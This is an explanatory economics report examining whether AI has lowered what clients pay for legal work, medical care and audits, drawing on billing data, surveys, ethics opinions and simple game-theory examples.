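Thomson Reuters calls the third row "productivity", but the term means something different in the trials. A lawyer who used AI to do the same work in half the time would bill fewer hours and so appear less productive in the Thomson Reuters data.

Law firms' rates kept rising steeply in the second quarter of 2026, and the year was on course to be the strongest for demand since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that large firms were slower to collect what clients owed them. In January, Thomson Reuters had pointed to forecasts of a contraction by mid-year, because many corporate legal departments planned to spend less.

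After a one-year rise of 7.3% in hourly rates, a matter costs the same only if it takes 6.8% fewer hours. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people in legal occupations said AI was saving them 3.5% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026. If lawyers spent 3.5% less time on each matter than before they used AI, that one-year rise would still increase the average bill by about 3.5%, roughly in line with inflation.

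Firms probably did not raise their rates because of AI. For years rates had grown about one percentage point faster than inflation. Inflation overtook rate growth in 2022, and firms responded with increases that soon far exceeded it. Thomson Reuters attributes the extra hours mainly to tariffs and upheaval in federal regulation, which led companies to seek legal advice. It also found that law firm leaders rarely cite AI to justify higher rates, and worry instead about having to prove that they are still worth their current rates. Profits per lawyer at the Am Law 100, the highest-grossing American firms, have risen by 53.7% since 2019, according to Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Experiencing Tectonic Shift* (2026), and part of that growth came before ChatGPT.

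These totals cannot show what clients would have paid without AI. They also don't show how many hours lawyers spend on each matter, since lawyers may be finishing each one sooner and taking on more.

Some clients cut their costs by switching firms. Am Law 100 lawyers now have an average standard rate of more than $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 elsewhere. Thomson Reuters says that clients moved so much work to cheaper firms that they paid less per hour on average in 2025 than in 2024. That would take a very large shift. Suppose a company buys 60 of every 100 hours from top firms at $1,000 and 40 from other firms at $600, for an average of $840. If both groups raise their rates by 7.3%, the company has to move another 15 of every 100 hours to the cheaper firms to bring its average just below $840.

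Yet the Am Law 100 billed slightly more hours in 2025 than in 2024, so the shift among the 184 firms must have been much smaller. If clients did pay less per hour, they may have used firms outside the sample or given more work to junior lawyers. Early in 2026, demand at midsize firms lagged and their rates grew more slowly, while the Am Law 100 raised rates by almost 10%, according to Thomson Reuters' *LFFI Q1 2026* (2026).

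Small and midsized firms have not moved away from hourly billing either. *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) covers a report by 8am, which sells billing and payment software to these firms. In the report, firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and flat fees became less common over the past year.

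### What lawyers may charge for saved time

Ethics guidance already rules out billing for hours not worked, the simplest way for a lawyer to keep AI's savings. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, a voluntary body that writes model rules for lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It applies the existing rule that a fee must be reasonable. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool to draft a pleading and an hour checking the draft, she may bill only an hour and a quarter, even if the job used to take her five hours.

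Under the opinion, a lawyer may also pass on what an outside vendor charges for using AI on a particular client's matter, but she should normally treat AI features built into her office software as overhead. She generally may not bill a client for time spent learning to use an AI tool unless the client asked her to use it.

The opinion warns that if AI makes fixed-fee work much faster, charging the same fee may be unreasonable. In the earlier ten-hour example, the firm that kept its fixed $4,000 fee after halving its hours could face that objection. The firm that doubled its hourly rate to $800 would face less risk, provided the client agreed to the rate and the total was reasonable, because the opinion sets no ceiling on rates.

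The opinion is only advisory, because state courts and bar authorities make the binding rules. A client who suspects overcharging must also know how the lawyer did the work, and few do. In a Juro survey of just over 130 in-house lawyers in Europe and the United States, only 7% said that their outside firms had adopted AI tools and disclosed it, while nearly 40% thought that firms were using AI without telling them (Colliander, 2026, *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt*).

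### Clients ask for a share

By September 2026, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, which are among the largest buyers of legal work, were pressing major law firms to show how their bills reflected efficiency gains from AI, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Citigroup had begun asking firms that bid for its work to explain their savings from AI. Morgan Stanley was moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and to alternatives to hourly fees.

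Competitive bidding could do more to lower fees than a request for an explanation, because it introduces the rival firm assumed in the bottom row of the ten-hour table. A bank can also judge legal work better than most clients can, because it employs its own lawyers.

In the Juro survey, 79% of in-house lawyers said clients should pay less if AI makes the work faster, but 84% had seen no noticeable reduction in fees or hours, and a tenth of all respondents said their costs had gone up. Most thought law firms kept all or most of the savings. Juro has a reason to publicize these complaints, because it sells contract software to in-house legal teams and gains when they bring work back from law firms. Still, the answers are consistent with the rates that firms themselves report.

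Many in-house lawyers may send less work to law firms because of AI. Almost half of those surveyed thought AI would let them take back 11–25% of the work they now send out, and another fifth thought they could take back more. Bringing work in-house could save a company money even if no law firm cut its rates.

Firms have reason to resist lower fees. Colliander cites a Thomson Reuters estimate that AI could free nearly 240 hours a year for each lawyer. A lawyer who bills 1,700 hours and cannot sell the freed hours to anyone else would have to raise her rate by 16% to earn the same amount. So far, demand has been strong enough for firms to both raise rates and sell more hours. Firms have been slow to adopt other ways of charging, partly because legal work is hard to predict. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Law survey in which 39% of firms had expected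 AI to move them towards alternative fees, but only 9% later saw it happen.

### The arms race

Clients might not save money even if their firm charged less for each document, because both sides in a dispute may respond by buying more documents. Curl and colleagues take their main historical evidence for this from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. The side that holds the documents pays to search them, so a party can run up its opponent's costs by asking for too much. The opponent can hide the useful documents among thousands of useless ones. In one case, lawyers printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper that was almost illegible and made the other side's lawyers feel sick. Each party hopes the other will accept a worse settlement to escape the expense, and lawyers on both sides earn more from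 longer reviews if they bill by the hour.

When company files became digital, lawyers could search them much faster, but they also had far more to search. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 39% after inflation. Where the parties use discovery, it accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page that reached a trial.

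Big companies and their lawyers have an interest in these figures because they would like to limit discovery. The companies may also have faced more or larger lawsuits. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too thin to prove what digitization did to costs. The evidence does suggest that faster searching was not enough to bring costs down.

In technology-assisted review, a later technology, lawyers label a sample of documents and software uses it to classify the rest. Chang cites research showing that this can find relevant documents more accurately and with less effort than having people read everything. He argues that discovery costs still did not fall, because lawyers could now review larger collections. Judges may also have allowed larger requests, since federal rules require requests to be proportional to the needs of the case, and a request looks more proportionate when each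 document costs less to review.

Merger and acquisition agreements also grew, from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, and their language became harder to read. John Coates, who measured this, argues that the additions were valuable responses to new legal risks. Other scholars argue that German contracts work about as well with far fewer words. If they are right, some of the length of American contracts would be due to a legal system in which parties expect to be sued.

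Curl and colleagues also consider what happens if AI makes drafting almost free. Judges would still have to decide cases, and clients would still have to understand what they sign. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Courts could then take longer over each case, hand more of the work to assistants or make it harder to sue. A client who waits an extra year for a ruling may settle for less, a loss that legal bills don't include.

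### A contest over $360,000

Economists often represent such a fight with a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are fighting over $360,000, each filing costs $10,000, and effort means the number of filings. If the plaintiff makes x filings and the defendant makes y, one more filing by the plaintiff adds about

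$360,000 × y ÷ (x + y)²

to what she can expect to win. She keeps filing until this equals the cost of a filing, and the defendant does the same. Because their costs are equal, x equals y, and the expression becomes $90,000 ÷ x. This equals $10,000 when x is nine. Each side therefore makes nine filings and spends $90,000, a quarter of the amount at stake.

If AI halves the cost of a filing for both sides, each side doubles its filings to 18 and still spends $90,000. The amount each side spends doesn't depend on the cost of a filing.

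| Who uses AI | Cost per filing | Filings by plaintiff and defendant | Each side's spending | Plaintiff's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10,000 | 9 and 9 | $90,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Plaintiff only | $5,000 for plaintiff, $10,000 for defendant | 16 and 8 | $80,000 | 2 in 3 |
| Both | $5,000 | 18 and 18 | $90,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Both, with a limit of nine filings each | $5,000 | 9 and 9 | $45,000 | 1 in 2 |

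If only the plaintiff uses AI, she expects to win $240,000 and spend $80,000, which leaves her $160,000 instead of $90,000. The defendant's expected loss, including his legal costs, rises from $270,000 to $320,000. He can bring it back to $270,000 by using AI too, and then neither side is better off than before, even though each was right to adopt it given what the other might do.

In the last row, a court limits the number of filings and the parties keep the whole saving. Courts already limit the length of many documents, though lawyers find ways around the limits. Chang notes that American appeal courts once allowed briefs of 50 pages, a limit dating from the typewriter era. In 1998 the rules committee concluded that computers had made the page limit virtually meaningless, because lawyers could fit so much more on a page.

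The model leaves out the merits of the case, but including them does not make spending fall. Suppose the facts help each side as much as three filings would, whatever the lawyers do. Each side then makes six filings at $10,000 each before AI, for $60,000, and 15 at $5,000 each afterwards, for $75,000. Spending rises because extra filings that were not worth $10,000 are worth $5,000. Real parties can also settle, and lawyers have only so many plausible arguments to make. Once those arguments run out, cheaper filings do make cases cheaper.

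### Where the argument fails

The arms race between opposing lawyers doesn't affect work without an opponent, such as a will, an uncontested divorce, an undisputed trademark or advice on whether a new product complies with the law. If fees for these services don't fall, there must be another cause, for example weak competition or fixed fees that nobody has renegotiated.

Litigation, including patent cases, made up 31% of the hours billed in 2024 by the large and midsize firms in the Thomson Reuters data. Corporate work accounted for 24%, real estate for 8% and tax for 3%. Negotiated deals are partly contests, but both sides also gain from a clear agreement that prevents later disputes. The model in its current form therefore describes less than a third of these firms' work.

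It also assumes that both sides have lawyers. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt collection cases lose by default because they never respond. Many of the claims have little merit. Using AI to write a first response may give a defendant who would otherwise certainly lose a real chance of winning, and the creditor may drop a weak case rather than pay to argue it. Here, cheaper legal work can produce a better result at a small cost, if the rules on who may give legal advice let people use it.

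Creditors can use AI too, however, and courts already have too little time to check their claims. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and a court attorney spends about four minutes on each, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers re-examined 188 cases that creditors had won by default and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

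Researchers built an AI assistant that checks whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and cites the evidence in the file. In a test on 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. Even so, the court that handles these cases might not save any time. Research assistants who checked the files by hand took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. With the same percentage saving, they would still need more than ten minutes, over twice what the court now spends. A court that used the AI to check every requirement would use more staff time, and fewer people would have to pay debts that the creditor could not prove.

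The strongest reply to the arms race argument is that the extra work may be worth having. A longer contract may prevent a lawsuit, and more research may help a judge reach the right answer. In the contest model, all the extra filings are waste because they don't change either side's chance of winning, but the model doesn't include whether the right side wins.

### More work on each matter, or more matters

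Chang expects AI to increase the total amount of legal work. He draws on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. Cheaper legal services could likewise attract people who now go without a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, has found that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems.

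Some of Chang's other reasons overlap with the arms race. When the Lexis database made legal research faster in 1973, lawyers researched more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours, and courts and clients came to expect that thoroughness. He also thinks that lawyers who get more done in an hour will be able to charge more per hour.

Rising revenue at law firms could mean that lawyers are doing more work on each matter or that cheaper legal help is bringing in new clients. In the first case, clients may pay as much per matter as before. In the second, the price of a matter must have fallen, even though the country as a whole may spend more on lawyers. Only a comparison of bills for similar matters before and after AI could distinguish the two, and firms rarely publish those bills.

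If AI cuts the hours per matter by 20%, lawyers will work fewer hours overall unless clients bring at least 25% more matters. Chang's evidence from energy does not support the idea that extra demand would cancel the whole saving. The review he cites found that people typically take back 20–40% of an efficiency saving by using more energy, with a further 20–30% from price effects in the case of oil. If AI saved 100,000 hours of legal work and clients used 40% of them for new work, total hours would still fall by 60,000. Demand may respond more strongly in law than in energy because so many people now get no legal help.

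Chang points out that a poor family may be unable to afford a lawyer at $25 an hour, let alone $250. He expects such families to benefit from AI mainly through legal aid clinics, which have fixed budgets and turn many people away. If AI cut the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80%, a clinic could represent five tenants for what it now spends on one, and its total spending would stay the same.

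## Has AI lowered what patients and insurers pay for medical care?

No billing study has found that AI has made visits to American doctors cheaper. Insurers think it has made them more expensive, because software that writes fuller notes lets doctors and hospitals charge more for the same care. Patients seldom know the price of a visit until the bill arrives, so they have less chance than a law firm's clients to argue about the fee.

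### From the note to the price

After a visit, the doctor writes a note, and she or a professional coder uses it to choose a billing code. Codes for ordinary office visits run from level 1 to level 5 for established patients, and new patients have a similar scale. The level depends on how complicated the doctor's decisions were or on how much time she spent on the patient that day. Coding intensity is how often visits or admissions carry codes for more complex, better-paid care.

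Medicare gives each code a number of relative value units (RVUs), which cover the doctor's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. It multiplies the total by a dollar amount, $32.35 in 2025, and adjusts for local costs. A level 4 visit is worth roughly four RVUs, or about $129, and a level 3 visit about $90. Private insurers negotiate their own rates, often as a multiple of Medicare's.

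If an insurer's price is $90 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4 visit, a patient who has not yet used up her deductible, the amount she must pay each year before insurance starts, pays the whole $40 difference when a visit moves up a level. A patient who owes 20% of each bill pays $8 of it, and the insurer recovers the other $32 from everyone through premiums.

An AI scribe that saves a doctor five minutes on a note does not change the payment, because the patient's problem is as complicated as before and the billing code stays the same. Medicare could lower the value of the code, but it relies heavily on surveys that ask doctors how long a service takes, and doctors lose income if they report shorter times.

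One exception is a visit that the doctor bills by time. A level 4 visit with an established patient requires 30 minutes, including time spent on the note. If a scribe cuts a 33-minute visit to 28, the visit qualifies only for level 3. But the doctor can bill by the complexity of her decisions instead if that gives a higher level.

### How much time scribes save

The largest controlled study is Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues' *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centres between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe. It compares changes in working time between the two groups, so a trend that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

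For every eight hours of scheduled patients, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes (10%) on documentation and 13 fewer minutes on electronic records overall. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. They saw about half a patient more per week, a 1.7% increase. A doctor with three such days a week would save 48 minutes, enough for two or three short visits, so clinicians must have used most of the time for something else. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they spent some of it checking notes and answering patients' messages.

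At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who did may differ from the rest. Only about a third of clinicians with a scribe used it in at least half of their visits. That group saved 27 minutes per eight hours and saw one more patient a week, but they may have used the scribe more because it suited their work.

Randomized trials avoid the bias that can arise when physicians choose whether to use an AI scribe. In one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods. Rotenstein and colleagues report that a trial of this design found 9.5% less documentation time with one product and no clear reduction with the other. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 13 studies of such tools, reports that physicians with either scribe felt less burdened.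 Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that their notes still contained clinically significant errors.

Most American studies infer working time from computer logs. In Singapore, Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, instead had observers time nine clinicians over 169 consultations. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but the consultations were not significantly shorter. Clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 70%. The extra attention probably improves care, but it does not make care cheaper to supply.

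AI scribes may reduce burnout among clinicians. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and the drop after only a month could partly reflect the scribe's novelty. If the effect lasts, it could eventually lower hospitals' costs, because they spend a lot replacing doctors who leave.

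Scribes also cost $300–500 per user per month, according to Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. She expects some employers to press clinicians for more visits to recover that cost. Competition may bring the price down, and Doximity has released a free scribe. *Policy brief*, a paper on the "coding arms race", argues that vendors now compete on how well their notes support higher billing.

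### Four sets of billing data

In *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, Trilliant Health, which sells data analysis to health care companies, examines six large American health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each system. For new patients, it rose by 13 to 20 points, including an increase from 60.5% to 80.0% in one system.

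Most of that period came before scribes were common, and Trilliant Health did not compare these systems with systems without scribes. The billing rules also changed in 2021, making the level depend less on how thoroughly the doctor recorded the patient's history and examination. Nationwide, the share of office visits billed at level 4 was already rising, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

Comparing 2021 with 2024 avoids most of the effect of the rule change. Between those years, the share of established patients' visits at the top two levels rose in every diagnosis group, including by about 2 percentage points for ear diseases and 16 for the group that includes check-ups and screening. Neprash has warned that scribes might turn preventive visits into visits about a problem, for which the patient may owe money. The large rise in the check-up and screening group is compatible with her concern,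 but the figures do not show which doctors used a scribe.

The insurers' main evidence comes from hospital admissions. Blue Health Intelligence analyses claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who would gain from paying hospitals less. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), it examined commercial claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Hospitals receive more for an admission if the patient has complications or other illnesses. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where coding intensity rose fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

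Because Wennberg and colleagues picked the first group for its growth, some gap was inevitable. To test whether patients were really sicker, they looked at women diagnosed with anemia from blood loss around childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. In hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Doctors can treat milder cases with iron, so a missing transfusion does not prove that a diagnosis was wrong. One insurer found stronger evidence when it audited maternity records at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of admissions. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria.

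The link to AI is weaker, because the claims do not show which hospitals used it. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, vendors' press releases and surveys. In one survey from late 2024, 60% of 43 nonprofit health systems were testing or using software that listens to visits. If such software raised coding wherever it was installed, more than a tenth of hospitals should have shown steep growth, although many were still only testing it. Hospitals also coded more and more admissions as complex in the 2010s, long before generative AI.

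The widely quoted $2.3 billion figure comes from a separate announcement, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research*. It combines $663 million of inpatient spending with at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending that "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. The estimate covers the same three years, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance managers. Wennberg and colleagues calculated the effect on inpatient costs by estimating what insurers would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. That method measures the cost of all extra coding, whatever caused it, so it cannot isolate AI's part.

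The $2.3 billion comes to about $37 per member over three years, counting only the 62 million members in the inpatient analysis. In September 2026 the association published a newer estimate of $942 million over two years, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. That estimate uses data through 2025, according to Emerson (2026) in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together.

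The third dataset does identify which doctors had a scribe. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted one with colleagues who did not. The university uses scribes and earns money from the visits, and a private gift supported part of the work. According to UCSF's summary, the study covered 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted a scribe, and nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, a rise of 5.8%, which is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rate.

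Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, according to TechTarget. That is a smaller percentage increase than the one in RVUs, so physicians either billed more for the average visit or billed for more services besides visits. It is unclear from the study whether they provided more care or recorded it better. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, which suggests that the notes supported the billing codes, or at least that insurers had not started to challenge them.

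Rotenstein and colleagues similarly estimated that revenue at their five centres rose by $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, compared with about $254 in San Francisco. The San Francisco centre supplied 552 of their 1,809 scribe users, so the two studies are not independent. Half an extra visit a week is about 2.1 a month, so the added revenue is about $79 per extra visit, less than the $90 Medicare usually pays for a level 3 visit in a doctor's office. The extra visits could therefore explain all the added revenue without clinicians billing visits at higher levels, though both estimates are uncertain.

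| Study | Data | Comparison group | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilliant Health | Office visits at six systems, 2018–2024 | None | Share at levels 4 and 5 up 7–12 points for established patients |
| Wennberg and colleagues | Commercial hospital admissions, April 2022–March 2025 | Other hospitals, with AI use unknown | Complex admissions up 13 points in the fastest-growing tenth and 4 points elsewhere |
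| Holmgren and colleagues | 1,565 physicians at one university, 2023–2025 | 867 physicians without a scribe | RVUs up 5.8% |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 2023–2025 | 6,772 clinicians without a scribe | Visits up 1.7%, revenue up $167 a month |

Vendors advertise much larger gains. *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute held with hospitals, insurers and technology companies. It cites a health system that earned an extra $1,004 per provider per month after adopting an AI scribe, a figure from a case study linked to the scribe's maker, Suki. Another vendor claims $13,000 per clinician per year. Vendors tend to publicize their most successful customers, but the academic studies may also understate the gain, since private insurers usually pay more than Medicare and clinicians at academic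 centres see fewer patients.

A late-2026 study, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), linked AI scribes to modest time savings and longer notes. Longer notes give coders more to work with, but the study did not settle what happened to bills. A nationwide study led by the University of Minnesota should test the effect on coding and spending more directly. Its funder, the NIHCM Foundation, has ties to health insurers.

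### Fuller records or higher bills

Hospitals and vendors argue that doctors used to leave out some of the work they had done, because they were tired or feared being accused of overcharging, and that AI corrects this. Insurers argue that AI adds diagnoses that don't affect the patient's treatment. Axios reports that insurers and providers at the Peterson workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, so they disagree mainly about why.

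The anemia figures partly support both sides. Hospitals where the diagnosis grew quickly started at 4.0% of maternity admissions, about half the 7.9% at the others, so part of the rise could be hospitals catching up on cases they had missed. But their rate then rose to 12.3%, while the rate at the other hospitals barely changed. The failed audit suggests that at least one hospital system was billing for illness that many of its patients did not have.

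In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, among other causes. Ageing may explain some of the slow national rise, but it doesn't explain well a 13-point jump within three years at a tenth of hospitals, especially among patients with commercial insurance, most of whom are under 65.

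Trilliant Health doubts that fraud explains its findings, because unrelated health systems would have had to conspire with each other or with their vendors. But even without conspiracy or fraud, hospitals would bill more if several vendors sold software that prompts doctors to record whatever raises the payment.

Patients and insurers pay more under either account, though. If a doctor had been billing level 3 for visits that deserved level 4, her patients were being undercharged, and an AI scribe ends that. PHTI likewise warns that more intensive coding raises costs even if it is accurate. Whether the higher price is fair depends on whether the lower price was an error, and patients might still gain if better records lead to better treatment.

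An audit could distinguish between the two explanations. Trilliant Health points out that scribes create a digital record of each visit, so an insurer and a hospital could compare the records from a sample of visits with the codes billed. They would need to agree on which patients' conversations the insurer may see, and the hospital would have to keep the recordings.

Insurers are planning for higher bills. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employers' health plans to grow by 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that this would be the fastest growth in 17 years. The forecast draws on what insurers say is driving their costs, so it is not independent evidence that AI is raising them. It can still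 raise premiums, because insurers set them in advance according to the costs they expect.

### How insurers push back

An insurer that thinks doctors are overcoding can pay for a lower level than the one on the claim, a practice called downcoding. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, announced that from October 2025 it would review level 4 and 5 office visits and reduce some by one level when the information on the claim did not seem to justify the code. A doctor who disagrees can send the patient's records and ask for the difference. By July 2026, at least one insurer was lowering many such claims unless the record supported them, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), a post on a medical coding trade blog.

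With the prices used above, downcoding a level 4 visit saves the insurer $40. If a clerk paid $30 an hour takes 20 minutes to appeal, the appeal costs $10 and is worth making if the chance of success is above 25%. If AI writes the appeal for $1, that threshold falls to 2.5%. Insurers can also use AI to respond, so both sides may end up processing more paperwork over the same $40, much as opposing lawyers file more motions. PHTI heard similar complaints about prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. One provider said the review queue kept growing because bots "don’t get tired of asking questions".

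An insurer could also cut the price of every visit to cancel the rise in coding. The table shows what happens if a scribe moves 10 of a doctor's 100 visits from level 3 to level 4, and the insurer then cuts both prices by 3.5%.

| Doctor | Level 3 visits at $90 | Level 4 visits at $130 | Payment for 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has a scribe | 50 | 50 | $11,000 |
| With a scribe | 40 | 60 | $11,400 |
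| With a scribe, after the price cut | 40 | 60 | about $11,000 |
| Without a scribe, after the price cut | 50 | 50 | about $10,600 |

The doctor with the scribe is again paid what she was at the start, while the doctor without one has lost almost $400 and has a reason to buy one. PHTI warns that insurers' responses may do the most harm to providers without these tools, who are more often small, rural or independent. If every doctor adopted a scribe, the insurer would pay what it did at the start and the doctors would have to pay for the software.

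Doctors and state politicians have resisted such policies. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn them, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. PHTI's workshop participants generally preferred adjusting prices to fighting over individual claims. Their suggestions included lower payments for level 4 and 5 visits at practices where coding suddenly rises and, in the longer run, new values for services that AI has made quicker.

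### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Medicare has already adopted a version of the second idea, though it did not design it for AI. In 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, cut the part of most services' value that reflects doctors' work by 2.5%. It reasoned that doctors get faster at a procedure with practice and better equipment, while the surveys behind the fee schedule rarely reflect the change. CMS arrived at 2.5% by adding up five years of a general productivity measure that Medicare already used to track doctors' costs.

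The adjustment lowers prices slightly to reflect productivity gains. If the doctor's work makes up half the value of a $200 procedure, the payment falls by $2.50, and a patient who owes 20% saves 50 cents. The payment for reading a scan falls whether or not the radiologist uses AI. But the adjustment exempts office visits and services billed by time, where doctors mostly use AI scribes, so a family doctor's payment for a visit stays the same even if a scribe writes every note.

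Medicare's total spending does not fall by the same amount either. The law requires CMS to offset large changes in the value of services, so the money it took from procedures in 2026 helped raise the payment per unit by about 0.5% for all services. The adjustment therefore moved some income from doctors who do procedures to those who mainly see patients in the office. That may be good policy, but it passes on little of any saving from AI to the people who pay for Medicare.

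CMS planned to repeat the adjustment every three years, so a second cut was not due in 2027. The payment changes CMS highlighted when it announced the 2027 rules in November 2026 are separate from that adjustment. One affects office visits: if a patient has a visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two. For a $130 visit and an $80 procedure, it will pay $194 instead of $210. CMS says the procedure's price already covers some of the work of the visit, which would be true without AI.

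Congress raised Medicare's payment rates by 2.5% for 2026 only. Unless it extends the increase, rates will fall by about 2% in January 2027, after accounting for small permanent increases. Many doctors will notice this drop before they notice the efficiency adjustment, which is about the same size. The drop has nothing to do with productivity, so a lower Medicare payment for an office visit in 2027 would not be a sign of savings from AI.

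### When nobody pays by the visit

Other ways of paying for care also leave the saving with the provider at first. A hospital that receives a fixed amount for an admission keeps whatever it saves on writing notes, and it can earn more by recording another diagnosis. Some insurers and medical groups receive a yearly payment for each patient. This gives them a reason to provide fewer visits, but the payment usually rises with the number and severity of the patient's recorded illnesses, so a scribe that records more of them can still increase it. Trilliant Health notes that the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding under Medicare's version of this system.

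In Britain's tax-funded National Health Service, patients get no bill that an AI scribe could raise, and general practices receive much of their income based on how many patients they have registered. Any saving from the scribe can go to taxpayers as a smaller budget, to staff as a shorter day, or to patients as more appointments. Clinicians in one region of England have used a scribe that can also draft letters and referrals, and *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* evaluates its introduction.

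A small, lasting increase in appointments could noticeably shorten waits. Suppose a clinic gets 100 referrals and sees 100 patients a week, and has 1,000 people waiting, so a new patient waits ten weeks. If scribes raised the number of patients seen by 1.7%, as at the five American centres, the list would shrink by about 88 people in a year and the wait would fall to about nine weeks. But in Singapore, visits did not get significantly shorter when doctors used a scribe. If British doctors also spent the time saved on the patient in front of them, the waiting list would not get shorter.

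## Have audit, tax and accounting fees fallen?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish what they pay their auditors, so audits have a public price record, unlike legal work. These fees reached a new high in 2025. Prices for tax returns and bookkeeping are harder to track because private clients don't disclose their bills, but accountants' hourly rates have been rising too.

### Who may sell what

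Listed companies have to buy an audit every year, and only a licensed firm may sign it. Tax work is less restricted. In most American states, anyone who registers with the federal tax authority can prepare federal returns for pay, though only lawyers, certified public accountants and federally licensed agents have unlimited rights to represent clients in disputes with it. Bookkeeping needs no licence.

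If entry rules matter as much as the theory implies, AI savings should reach bookkeeping clients first and audit clients last. Thousands of potential rivals could undercut a bookkeeper who keeps her old price after AI has halved her work. Fees for simple tax returns should change much as bookkeeping fees do, and fees for complicated corporate returns more as audit fees do.

When AI lowers the cost of an audit, the fee probably stays the same until the client asks other firms to bid. An audit firm that charges less sells more audits only if it takes clients from a rival, and it has little reason to try because it has few rivals and clients seldom switch. The competitive pass-through formula would give buyers nearly the whole saving, since a listed company must have an audit and its demand hardly responds to price, but the formula assumes that sellers undercut one another.

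### Record audit fees

Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) covers 20 years of fees that companies reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Audit fees totaled $18.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in the series, although the fewest companies (6,674) reported any. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) collected 69% of the total, and their share has stayed close to that for two decades.

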